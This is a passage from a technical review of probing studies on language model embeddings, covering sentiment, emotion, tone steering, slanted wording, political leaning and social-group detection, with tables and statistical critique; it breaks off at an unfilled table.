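The 2021 survey also explains that sentiment is relatively easy to recognise because it has distinctive marker words. Changing those words is often enough for a transfer to count as successful, and a probe can rely on the same words. But sentiment isn't easier than formality on every dataset. Ostheimer and colleagues' probes on RoBERTa-large were about four points more accurate on formality than on the sentiment of Amazon reviews.

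### Three Llama models and four datasets

The most extensive search for sentiment in a family of models is *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025). It covers Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all tuned to follow instructions, and four datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film reviews | positive, negative | 6,920 | 1,821 |
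| IMDB | film reviews | positive, negative | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | film reviews | positive, negative | 8,530 | 1,066 |
| Emotion | tweets | joy, sadness, anger, fear, love, surprise | 6,000 | 2,000 |

The researchers trained twelve kinds of classifier on the frozen vectors, including logistic regression, support vector machines (SVMs), decision trees and several neural networks. They also compared six pooling rules: mean, max, min, last-token, a concatenation of the mean, max and min vectors, and training-free attention pooling. The attention rule averages the entries of each token's vector and gives more weight to tokens with higher averages.

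The table shows the best accuracy for each model and dataset, the best with last-token pooling, and the best from prompting the same model. Accuracies are in percent, with the layer in brackets. The three models have 16, 28 and 32 layers, numbered from 0.

| Model | Dataset | Best probe | Best last-token probe | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | SST-2 | 94.50 (10) | 93.52 (8) | 72.10 |
| 1B | IMDB | 94.00 (8) | 90.09 (8) | 68.98 |
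| 1B | Rotten Tomatoes | 89.39 (8) | 87.89 (8) | 69.23 |
| 1B | Emotion | 78.80 (1 and 10) | 68.30 (7) | 34.75 |
| 3B | SST-2 | 95.94 (5) | 95.22 (13) | 91.54 |
| 3B | IMDB | 95.23 (4) | 91.77 (13) | 93.06 |
| 3B | Rotten Tomatoes | 90.90 (3) | 89.49 (13) | 87.43 |
| 3B | Emotion | 82.20 (1) | 69.40 (4) | 46.45 |
| 8B | SST-2 | 96.05 (3) | 95.33 (14) | 93.41 |
| 8B | IMDB | 95.79 (4) | 92.73 (11) | 94.61 |
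| 8B | Rotten Tomatoes | 92.03 (9 and 14) | 91.83 (14) | 90.24 |
| 8B | Emotion | 86.85 (0) | 68.85 (4) | 56.05 |

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive and negative sentiment is easiest to detect in the middle layers, while the six emotions are easiest to detect in the early layers. They also conclude that the last token is not always the best choice, that larger models represent sentiment better, and that probes generally work better than prompts.

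### Thousands of probes, one test set

Combining the 76 layers across the three models with six pooling rules and twelve classifiers gives 5,472 combinations per dataset. The paper describes a training set and a test set for each dataset but no validation set, and it ranks the combinations by test accuracy, so the winning scores are partly luck. The 8B model alone has 2,304 combinations. If all of them had a true accuracy of 92% on Rotten Tomatoes and made independent errors, the best would still score between 94% and 95% on the 1,066 test sentences. Real combinations make many of the same errors, so the actual overstatement is probably much smaller, but many of the differences between combinations are also small.

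The results do not show whether an early or a middle layer is better for classifying sentiment, because the differences are too small. On SST-2, the 8B model's best probe uses layer 3 and labels 1,749 of the 1,821 sentences correctly, while the second-best uses layer 14 and labels 1,748 correctly. The 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, or 16 sentences. On IMDB, the probe on layer 4 labels two more of the 7,000 reviews correctly than the probe on layer 16, and on Rotten Tomatoes layers 9 and 14 tie.

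The middle-layer peak is consistent only for last-token pooling, where the best layer for positive and negative sentiment is always between a third and halfway through the model. This is probably because information from the rest of the sentence takes several layers to reach the last token's vector, while averaging includes every word's own vector from the start. The peak may therefore show where sentiment has reached the last token, rather than where the model first represents it.

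Other models also encode a lot of sentiment information very early. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed four diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage in several steps. In the two larger ones, Dream and LLaDA, linear probes reached 88.5% and 86.4% accuracy at layer 0, which the study attributes to rich input embeddings. Dream's accuracy rose to 97.6% by layer 13.

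The case against relying on the last token is stronger, but it depends on the dataset. The best alternative beat the last token by 10.5 to 18 points of accuracy on Emotion and 3.1 to 3.9 on IMDB, far more than sampling error would explain. The gap was at most one point on SST-2 and 0.2 to 1.5 points on Rotten Tomatoes, where the margin of error for the 8B model was about 1.6. The comparison also favors the alternatives, because the best of five scores is more likely to be high by chance than a single score.

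Accuracy rises with model size on every dataset, but larger models also produce longer vectors. The concatenated vectors have 6,144 entries for the 1B model and 12,288 for the 8B model. Wieting and Kiela found that longer vectors can raise sentiment accuracy even when a random matrix produces them, so part of the improvement may come from vector length rather than better representations. Testing an untrained copy of each model would help separate the two explanations, but the paper does not do this. It also has no control task and no classifier based on word counts.

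### Emotion in the first layers

A word-count baseline would have been especially useful for the six emotions. The 8B model's best result comes from layer 0. The researchers report that the model cut off there has 743 million parameters, which matches the input embeddings plus one layer. After one layer, a token's vector probably still depends mostly on the token itself. A probe on the mean, maximum and minimum of these vectors could therefore work much like a word counter, detecting whether a tweet contains a word such as "scared" or "furious". This would also explain why last-token pooling does so badly on Emotion.

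The labels may make this easier. Saravia, Liu and colleagues (2018) collected tweets with 339 hashtags and used the hashtags as emotion labels in *CARER*, the paper that Di Palma and colleagues cite for the dataset. A tweet with #depressed or #grief counted as sad. They replaced the hashtags with a placeholder so that a classifier could not use them to predict the label, but someone who tags a tweet #depressed may well use similar words in the rest of it.

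Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, did run a word-count baseline, on the same 3B Llama model but different texts. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", with ten emotion labels. They chose the layer by cross-validation and used the test set once, for the selected probe. The probe reached 63.6%, compared with 54.6% for a TF-IDF classifier and 10% for guessing. Word frequencies alone therefore account for about 83% of the improvement over chance. Sampling error on 800 test texts would not easily explain the remaining nine points, so the model's vectors do add information beyond word frequencies.

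Their best layer was 11 of 28, with similar results from about layer 8 to layer 17. Di Palma and colleagues found that layer 1 of the same model was best for emotion, so the position of the peak is not a fixed property of the model. The datasets and pooling rules differ, and emotion in tweets may depend more on single words than emotion in descriptions of situations does. For example, a sentence about a broken window can suggest anger without naming an emotion.

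*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found no emotion information in the input embeddings, where its probes scored 14%, which is chance for seven labels. The probes did best in the middle-to-late layers. The study describes its layer-0 vectors as containing no information gathered from the whole text. Averaging the embeddings of all the words would have combined that information without further processing by the model, so this result does not contradict the high scores with pooled vectors.

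*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to doubt early peaks. Some of its probes did well in very early layers but poorly when applied to later ones, which the study interprets as a sign that they had learned shortcuts such as sentence length. They may have, but a probe can also fail on another layer because that layer encodes the same information along a different direction.

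### Asking for the emotion moves the peak

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that last-token emotion probes worked best in the middle layers. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) suspected that this result differed from Di Palma and colleagues' because the studies used different prompts and datasets. They trained logistic regressions on last-token vectors from the same three Llama models and two Gemma models, adding different instructions to the text. The table shows the 8B Llama model's best results on the Twitter emotion data.

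| Text given to the model | Best accuracy (%) | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 57 | 3–7 |
| Tweet with an instruction to identify the emotion | 81 | 25–27 |
| Tweet with a longer version of that instruction | 58 | 5–9 |
| Tweet with the instruction and a few examples | 78 | 24–26 |

Without an instruction, accuracy peaked early in the model and then fell slightly, to between 51% and 54% in the second half. With the short instruction, accuracy kept rising until near the end. Maheswaran and Desarkar explain that a model about to name the emotion needs this information to predict its next word, whereas a model without that task can replace it with more useful information.

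The longer instruction complicates this explanation because it had the same purpose as the short one but removed almost all of the improvement. Asking for the emotion is therefore not enough to move the peak, and the exact wording seems to matter. Without an instruction, the last token may also be an ordinary word or a full stop, so its vector is unlikely to summarise the tweet.

The clarity of the text also matters. On passages that a language model had written to evoke particular emotions, the same probes reached 89% by layer 3 without any instruction. Directions computed from these passages also worked on other datasets. One distinguished angry tweets from others in 86% of pairs, about as well as a direction computed from the tweets themselves (86.5%). This transfer is better evidence of a general representation of anger than accuracy on a single dataset, although both figures come from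 the best of 32 layers.

### Why the probes beat the prompts

The 8B model's probes beat its best prompts by 1.2 to 2.6 points on the three film-review datasets and by 30.8 points on Emotion. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 6,000 to 8,530 labelled texts, while the prompts contained at most two examples for film reviews and six for emotions. A probe can learn how the Emotion dataset distinguishes love from joy, while a model prompted with so few examples may give a reasonable answer that differs from the label.

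The prompts also limited what the models could do. The "chain-of-thought" prompt, which is supposed to make a model reason step by step, instructed it to reason privately and output only the label's number, so the model could not write out its reasoning. With this prompt, the 1B model scored almost exactly 50% on all three film-review datasets, which suggests that the prompt failed rather than that the model could not recognise sentiment.

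Fine-tuned encoders are a fairer comparison because they also learn from labelled texts. DeBERTaV3-large, which has 418 million parameters, reached 95.99% on SST-2, classifying one fewer sentence correctly than the best Llama probe. It was slightly better on Emotion (87.65% against 86.85%) but clearly worse on Rotten Tomatoes (86.71% against 92.03%).

### One event in eight tones and audiences

High probe accuracy does not show how much of the difference between positive and negative texts a single sentiment direction accounts for. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues identified such a direction and tested its effect on model output. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) investigated what remains after removing one.

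GPT-4o invented neutral events, each with a positive and a negative outcome. The dataset contains the 221 events for which GPT-4o produced a complete set of texts. In one event, a restaurant changes a reservation time and explains the change either clearly or badly. GPT-4o wrote eight versions of each outcome, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), for a total of 221 × 8 × 2 = 3,536 texts. A human annotator checked 80 sampled items and found the intended tone or audience, event and sentiment in all of them.

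For event *s* and tone or audience *u*, the researchers subtracted the negative text's vector from the positive one's:

Δ(s, u) = h(positive) − h(negative)

They summed these differences over 155 training events and scaled the result to length 1 to get the sentiment direction *B*, which is the difference-of-means direction computed from matched pairs. They then tested *B* on 33 other events with Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The table shows medians across layers.

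| Model and pooling | Cosine with *B*, tones | Cosine with *B*, audiences | Share of a pair's squared difference along *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mean | 0.962 | 0.969 | 18.8% |
| Mistral, mean | 0.965 | 0.966 | 18.0% |
| Gemma, mean | 0.968 | 0.963 | 17.2% |
| Llama, last token | 0.957 | 0.966 | 24.4% |
| Mistral, last token | 0.953 | 0.960 | 19.2% |
| Gemma, last token | 0.975 | 0.975 | 30.1% |

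The cosines are close to 1, yet *B* accounts for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference between a positive text and its negative counterpart, so removing the part along *B* leaves a difference 83% to 91% as long as the original.

### How a stable direction can leave a large remainder

The two results are compatible because the cosines compare averages, while the shares describe single pairs. Suppose *B* is (1, 0) and two pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). Each difference has a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5, of which only 1, or 20%, lies along *B*. But the parts that don't lie along *B* cancel out in the average, which is (1, 0) and has a cosine of exactly 1 with *B*.

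The same reasoning roughly predicts the reported cosines. If 20% of a typical squared difference lies along *B*, the remainder is twice as long as the shared part. Averaging over 33 events with unrelated remainders would shrink the remainder by a factor of √33, to about 0.35 times the shared part. Allowing for a similar but smaller error in *B* itself, the expected cosine is about 0.93. Each event also appears in four tones or for four audiences, and if the remainders of those versions were unrelated too, the cosine would be about 0.98. The reported values of 0.953 to 0.975 fall between these two estimates. For a single pair, the shares imply a cosine of only about 0.41 to 0.55.

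A large remainder does not necessarily make a probe less accurate, because the remainder is perpendicular to *B* and so does not change a text's score along *B*.

Some of the remainder depends on tone and audience. Du and colleagues averaged the training remainders for each tone and assigned each test remainder to the tone with the nearest average, then did the same for audiences. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels among the versions of each event. Accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results by 11 to 36 points for tone and 5 to 33 points for audience, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

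It is less clear how much tone and audience contribute to the remainder, because a classifier needs only a small consistent difference to be accurate. The facts also differ from event to event. For example, the difference between a clear and a confusing message about a reservation is not the same as the difference between an organised and a disorganised report. Much of the remainder may therefore be content that changes with sentiment, even in texts designed to keep the event fixed.

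### Steering tone without reversing sentiment

Du and colleagues also tested whether they could change the tone of Llama's output without changing its sentiment. They computed a direction for each tone by comparing that tone's vectors with the average of all four tones, and removed any component along *B*. They then prompted the model to describe an event in one tone while adding the direction for another tone at layer 20.

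GPT-4o compared the steered sentences with sentences written under four other conditions: no steering, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. It judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8%), including 318 of the 320 that tested steering between formal and casual. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same sentences and chose the steered one in 93.6% of comparisons. Of the 152 steered sentences, 150 kept the requested sentiment, though the prompt still specified a positive or negative outcome, which presumably helped.

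This experiment supports the claim that tone has its own directions, which can change wording while mostly leaving the opinion intact. It does not show that the remainder controls tone, because subtracting a negative text from a positive one in the same tone cancels anything the tone adds to both. If formal wording raises one vector entry by 3 in every text, that change appears in the steering direction but not in the remainder. The remainder captures only how tone alters the gap between positive and negative texts, and averaging over both sentiments removes that effect from the steering direction.

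The formal–casual direction also worked on a small set of human-written sentences. A writer took ten events that were not used to compute the direction and wrote a formal and a casual version of each event's positive and negative outcomes, making 20 pairs. The direction ranked 18 of the pairs correctly, while random directions averaged about 10.

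## Bias: slanted wording, political leaning and social groups

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, found that a linear probe can separate sentences like "He is a doctor" from sentences like "She is a doctor" almost perfectly in all six language models they tested. The vectors evidently record whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, which a model needs to choose the right pronoun later. The result does not show that the model associates doctors with men, although researchers often call such a classifier a bias probe.

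Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three properties of a text:

- Slanted wording presents something in a way that is not neutral, such as "pilfered from" instead of "based on".
- Political leaning is the position of a text or its author between left and right.
- Social group means the gender, ethnicity, age group or similar category that a text mentions or its author belongs to.

A probe for slanted wording, political leaning or social group predicts a label of the text. A model could represent all three accurately and still treat every group and party alike. To study a model's own bias, researchers need labels for what the model does. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) uses MLP probes to predict whether a model chooses a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one or "unknown". It scores the probes by how often they match the model's choice, whether or not that choice is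 correct.

### Neutralised sentences from Wikipedia

Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, and editors often cite this rule when they reword a sentence. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, used such edits to build the Wiki Neutrality Corpus:

1. They collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 in which the editor's justification referred to the rule.
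2. They discarded revisions that changed more than one sentence, corrected spelling or grammar, or added references. They also discarded very small changes and those that replaced more than half of the words.
3. They matched each old sentence with its new version by the words and phrases the two shared.

This left 181,496 pairs, in which the old sentence counts as biased and the new one as neutral. In one pair, an editor changed the description of Go from "the deepest game in the world" to "one of the deepest games".

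Some of these labels are wrong, because editors also make other changes while citing the rule. Pryzant and colleagues checked 500 pairs by hand and found that 5.6% had nothing to do with bias, but the share may be higher. For *WIKIBIAS*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected similar edits and had trained annotators label 4,099 pairs. The annotators found bias in only 3,400 of the original sentences, so 17% of the automatic "biased" labels were wrong.

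The pairs control for topic, which matters because neutralising edits are more common in articles on history and politics than in those on science. The corpus also includes 385,639 unedited sentences, each found next to an edited one. Using these as the neutral class would introduce a difference in length, since they average 23 words and the biased sentences average 28.

### One word in twenty-six

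In 55,503 of the pairs, the editor changed or deleted a single word. The sentences in these pairs average 26 words, so such a change is hard to detect from a mean-pooled embedding. If one of 26 vectors changes, the mean moves by 1/26 (about 4%) of the difference between the old and new vectors, apart from any effect on the vectors of the surrounding words.

Suppose a slanted word in a 26-word sentence scores 1 point higher than its neutral replacement along some direction, and the scores of the other 25 words vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 for reasons unrelated to slant. The slanted word raises the sentence's average by 1/26, or 0.038, while the other words make that average vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √25/26, or 0.096. Even the best threshold would then label only about 58% of sentences correctly. The same direction would rank every matched pair correctly,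 because both versions share the other 25 words. A probing study on this corpus should therefore report how often the probe ranks the original above the edited version, as well as its accuracy on single sentences.

People find the task hard too. When Pryzant and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the word an editor had changed, the crowdworkers were right 54% of the time. Zhong and colleagues' annotators agreed much better on which edits removed bias (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they saw each sentence before and after the edit.

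### Many fine-tuned detectors, hardly any probes

Very few studies probe frozen sentence vectors for slanted wording. Rivera Soto and colleagues' benchmark STEB has no group of datasets for slanted wording, and its probing task covers only countable linguistic features. Almost all published detectors fine-tune the encoder, so their scores are not evidence of what its frozen vectors encode.

*Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Dadu, Pant and Mamidi, 2020) reports 71.6% on the full Wikipedia corpus with a combination of fine-tuned encoders. Other studies use BABE, a collection of roughly 4,000 sentences from US news outlets that experts labelled as biased or not. These include *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun, 2026), *To Bias or Not to Bias* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2025)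 and *HierBias* (2026). All scores in the last column of the table come from fine-tuned models.

| Study | Dataset | Measure | Words only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dadu and colleagues | Wiki Neutrality Corpus | accuracy | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | WIKIBIAS | accuracy | – | 73.0% |
| *HierBias*, RoBERTa-base | BABE | F1 | 0.623 | 0.763 |
| Fahs and colleagues, RoBERTa-base | BABE | macro-F1 | – | 0.85 |
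| Ghosh and colleagues, RoBERTa-base | BABE | macro-F1 | – | 0.926 |

A classifier that always answered "neutral" would score 59.5% on the WIKIBIAS test set, so even 73.0% is a modest result. The three BABE scores for the same encoder differ by 16 points, which must come from the training or testing procedure. The highest score is doubtful because Ghosh and colleagues describe fine-tuning their model on the full dataset and cross-validating it on the same data, so its training data may have included the test sentences. The same detector scored 0.831 when tested in *HierBias*.

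Detectors trained on BABE also transfer poorly. Fahs and colleagues' models lost 15 to 21 points on BASIL, another collection of news articles. BASIL counts a sentence as biased even if it slants the story only through its choice of facts, which a detector of slanted wording isn't trained to detect. The experts who labelled BABE agreed only moderately (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so "biased" is not a precise target even within one dataset.

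Pryzant and colleagues ran a probe-like test, training a new layer on an encoder's word vectors to find the word an editor had changed. The layer was right 74.5% of the time. But they had already trained the encoder to neutralise Wikipedia sentences, so the result is not evidence about pre-training either.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) uses a probe on embeddings to measure which side a passage takes. For each combination of model, language and topic, it trains a logistic regression on ten passages arguing for a position and ten arguing against it, then scores each of ten supposedly neutral passages between −1 and 1. The probe's training accuracy would be meaningless with only 20 training embeddings. It is better evidence that simple distances to each side's average embedding gave almost the same rankings, with correlations of at least 0.95 for the same embedding model. Rankings from different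 embedding models agreed less well, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.90.

### Political leaning from a name

The best-known probes for political leaning use prompts that name politicians rather than political text. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) gave three 7-billion-parameter models prompts asking for a statement by each of 552 US politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress, followed by the opening words of the answer. The probes were trained to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on voting records and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

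The researchers probed attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that gather information from other tokens. They fitted a separate ridge regression to each of Llama-2-7b-chat's 1,024 heads. They trained on half of the politicians and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Model | Best linear probe | Best MLP probe | Average of the 32 best heads |
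|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.870 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.864 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.885 |

MLP probes did no better overall than linear ones, which supports the claim that the models represent the scores linearly. With randomly shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15, roughly the highest that a thousand probes with no predictive power would reach by chance on a sample of this size. Choosing the best head therefore explains little of the result.

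Party membership explains much more. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and do not overlap on the scale, which is roughly true of recent Congresses. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. The reported values are higher, so the probes capture some differences within parties, but 0.75 is a much more demanding baseline than 0.15. Shuffling the scores within each party would measure this baseline directly.

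The prompts contain little besides the politician's name, so the models may simply have memorised facts about well-known politicians. Kim and colleagues tested this by applying the same probes, without retraining, to prompts naming 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with a media-monitoring company's ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. The probes had therefore detected something that politicians and news outlets share. It could still be knowledge of reputations, since a model can learn from its training text that an outlet is conservative, just as it can learn that a senator is.

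They also applied the probes to essays while the models were writing them. The scores moved towards the liberal end during arguments for immigration and towards the conservative end during arguments against it. This is closer to detecting political leaning in text, but they gave only examples and did not measure accuracy.

A single left–right axis may also mix different political concepts, as Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions of the kind Kim and colleagues had found. These directions worked well for detecting political bias in text but less well for simulating how people vote.

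### Political leaning from a tweet

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and predicted the author's party from the text of each tweet, with logistic regressions on last-token vectors from Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.70 in the first few layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. At layer 18, the cross-validated AUROC was 0.935.

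When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4% of the time. This accuracy is not directly comparable with the probe's AUROC, but the probe's scores allow a rough conversion. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same direction, reports an average score of −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican ones, with standard deviations of 0.073 and 0.097. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold between the averages would classify about 83% of the tweets correctly. That is well above the prompted model's accuracy, though the probe learned from many labelled tweets and the prompted model did not.

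The high score does not show what the probe detects. The parties tweet about different subjects, and each member of Congress wrote hundreds of tweets on average. If one member's tweets are in both the training and the test set, a probe can score well by recognising that member's favourite topics, slogans or hashtags. A stricter test would put all of a member's tweets in either the training or the test set, and compare the parties' tweets on the same issue.

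The difference of means reached an AUROC of only 0.715 at layer 18. Tam takes the gap between this and the trained probe's score as evidence that partisanship has several dimensions in the model. But the same gap could arise with a single partisan direction if the trained probe also cancels out topic.

The style model LISA gives a very different result for both slanted wording and political leaning. Patel and colleagues tested how well the scores behind its entries matched labels in existing datasets:

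| Dataset | Correlation with the labels |
|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, sentiment | 0.788 |
| Wikipedia bias | 0.014 |
| Political slant | 0.005 |

For Wikipedia bias, the model scored the statement "The author has a biased point of view", and for political slant, "The author is a Democrat". LISA's scores come from a model that Patel and colleagues trained on GPT-3's descriptions of Reddit posts, not from a probe, so the near-zero correlations do not show that an encoder's vectors lack this information. Patel and colleagues told GPT-3 to describe style without mentioning specifics of the topic, though topic may be the clearest sign of a writer's party. One slanted word in a Wikipedia sentence is also unlikely to make its author sound biased overall.

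### Social groups in eight datasets

The broadest test of social-group probes is *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* by Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026). Methods that remove gender or ethnicity from embeddings usually assume that a linear probe can find these attributes, but most studies had checked this only for binary gender. Schröder and colleagues compared linear probes with MLP probes with one hidden layer, using mean-pooled vectors from the last layer of models with up to 7 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's embedding models.

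The table shows the linear probe's range of average scores across model families. The score is PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect probe. The last column gives the better probe where the difference was statistically significant. Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by a standard deviation, measures the size of that difference.

| Dataset | Texts and labels | Linear PR-AUC | Better probe |
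|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | biographies, gender taken from pronouns | 0.97–1.00 | – |
| WinoQueer | written statements about LGBTQ+ people | 0.99–1.00 | – |
| StereoSet | written stereotypes about several groups | 0.54–0.99 | – |
| CrowS-Pairs | written stereotypes about several groups | 0.24–0.80 | linear (0.35) |
| TwitterAAE | tweets, African-American English dialect | 0.50–0.94 | MLP (0.55) |
| Jigsaw | online comments, any group mentioned | 0.16–0.60 | MLP (0.47) |
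| SBIC | hate-speech data, groups targeted | 0.08–0.31 | linear (0.10) |
| ImplicitHate | hate-speech data, groups targeted | 0.11–0.23 | – |

BIOS is easy because its label comes from words in the text, such as "she". In SBIC and ImplicitHate, a group is labeled only if the text attacks it, so a probe that detects every mention will produce false positives. Of the eight datasets, only TwitterAAE labels the style of a text instead of whom it is about.

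### Why rare groups get low scores

PR-AUC depends on how common a group is, so the scores in the table are not comparable between datasets. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group's texts that the probe flags. If a group makes up a share π of all texts, and the probe flags a share *r* of the group's texts and a share *f* of the others, then

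precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

A probe's precision depends on how common the target texts are. For example, a probe might flag 80% of the texts about a group and 10% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 texts are about the group, it flags 400 correctly and 50 wrongly, so its precision is 89%. If only 50 are about the group, it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, and its precision falls to 30%. Its AUROC would not change, because it separates the texts equally well in both cases.

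Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the group's share of the texts. A score of 0.20 is ten times chance for a group that appears in 2% of the texts, but no better than chance for a group that appears in 20%. Schröder and colleagues found no clear correlation between the scores and how common the groups were, and suspect that differences in labelling hide it. These differences in chance level don't affect the comparison between linear and MLP probes, because both use the same texts.

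### Linear probes win by very little

Across all results, the linear probe outperformed the MLP probe by only *d* = 0.079. This difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01) mainly because there were so many comparisons. If *d* is in standard deviations of the paired differences, the reported test result implies about 4,000 comparisons, and the linear probe would score higher in about 53% of them if the differences were normally distributed. Results for the same model and dataset are also not independent, so the difference is probably less certain than the p-value suggests. The extra capacity of an MLP probe usually doesn't seem to improve results.

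The exceptions depend on the model as well as the dataset. Linear probes did better on BERT, RoBERTa and especially OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models (*d* = 0.58). MLP probes did better on DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B, Pythia-410m and the large XLNet model, but not consistently on other sizes of Llama, Pythia and XLNet. On TwitterAAE, training failed to converge for many models, and text-embedding-3, generally the best on other datasets, did no better than random guessing. Schröder and colleagues suggest that information about dialect may be lost before the last layer. If so, probing earlier layers should recover it.

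An MLP probe might do better on a dataset only because it learns patterns specific to that dataset's labels. To check this, the researchers trained both probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, mainly with models on which the MLP probe had done well. They left out TwitterAAE.

- After training on Jigsaw, the MLP probe scored 0.116 higher on Jigsaw itself and 0.039 to 0.070 higher on the other six datasets.
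- After training on SBIC, it scored 0.056 lower on SBIC and 0.056 to 0.144 lower on five of the others. On BIOS, the two probes were about equal.
- With most other training sets, the results were mixed or the difference was small.

The Jigsaw advantage is therefore not just overfitting to Jigsaw's labels. Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training texts as SBIC or ImplicitHate, and the MLP probe may need that much data. Llama-3.2-1B is an exception, because its MLP probe beat the smaller probe even after training on SBIC, by 0.228 when tested on BIOS. All these figures are differences between the two probes, so they do not show how well either one transfers.

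### The author's gender and age

An author's group is usually harder to detect than a group the text names. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) were among the first to look for an author's group in frozen vectors. They trained MLP probes on mean-pooled vectors from RoBERTa and DeBERTa to predict whether a man or a woman wrote a review or post, and whether a reviewer was under 35 or over 45. They also measured description length, and the two methods gave consistent results.

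Accuracy depended heavily on the source of the text. With RoBERTa-large, the F1 score for gender was 80.7% on Facebook posts by public figures but only 57.3% on posts by members of Congress. Lauscher and colleagues suggest that people reveal less of their gender in more formal settings. DeBERTa was better at judging grammaticality but no better at this task.

Models with more pre-training data did better. The average F1 score rose by 0.3 points between models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words, but by 8.6 points between 1 billion and 30 billion. The type of text may explain part of that jump. The models with less data had learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, whereas RoBERTa's training data also included news and web pages, which are probably closer to social media.

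### When a weak probe proves little

Many posts contain no clue to their author's group, which limits any probe. Hai and Li work out how much. Suppose a share α of the texts contains a clear clue and the rest contain none. AUROC compares one text from each group. If at least one of the two contains a clue, the probe can rank them correctly, and if neither does, it has to guess. When the clues are unmistakable, their formula for the highest possible AUROC simplifies to

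1 − (1 − α)²/2.

A probe's AUROC can reach 1 if every text contains a clue to the social group, but only about 0.76 if 30% of the texts do, however well the model represents the groups. This limit applies to MLP probes too. In the models Hai and Li tested, AUROC fell from about 1.0 to between 0.55 and 0.75 when only some of the texts contained a clue.

With few test texts, a score of 0.55 may be indistinguishable from chance. The smallest share of informative texts that a study can detect shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving that share takes four times as many texts. Hai and Li recommend calculating the necessary sample size in advance and, if a probe fails on a smaller sample, describing the result as "underpowered" instead of calling the model unbiased.

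## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe and a model's later layers receive the same vectors but may use different information from them. In the earlier four-sentence example, the formal apology and request have the embeddings (3, 1) and (1, −1), and the informal ones have (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). Suppose the next layer passes on only the second entry, which is 1 for an apology and −1 for a request. A probe can still predict formality perfectly from the first entry, but formality has no effect on what the model does afterwards.

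Pooling adds another complication because the model usually doesn't compute the average of its token vectors. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček studied how BERT represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Probes can recover this from the vectors of all the words, but interventions showed that BERT uses it only in the vectors of the subject and the words that agree with it. Probing measures could not identify those words. A formality probe on mean-pooled vectors may likewise rely on tokens whose formality never affects the output.

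### Properties that could not help with the task

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* tested whether encoders keep information that is useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues filtered 392,702 training pairs to keep only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help. They made a similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. They trained encoders on each set and, for comparison, on the same number of pairs sampled from the full data. They then froze the encoders and trained MLP probes to predict tense, subject number or object number.

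The table shows probe accuracy in percent for one of their four encoders, an LSTM that averages its token vectors. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Training pairs | Pre-trained word vectors, property varied | Pre-trained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
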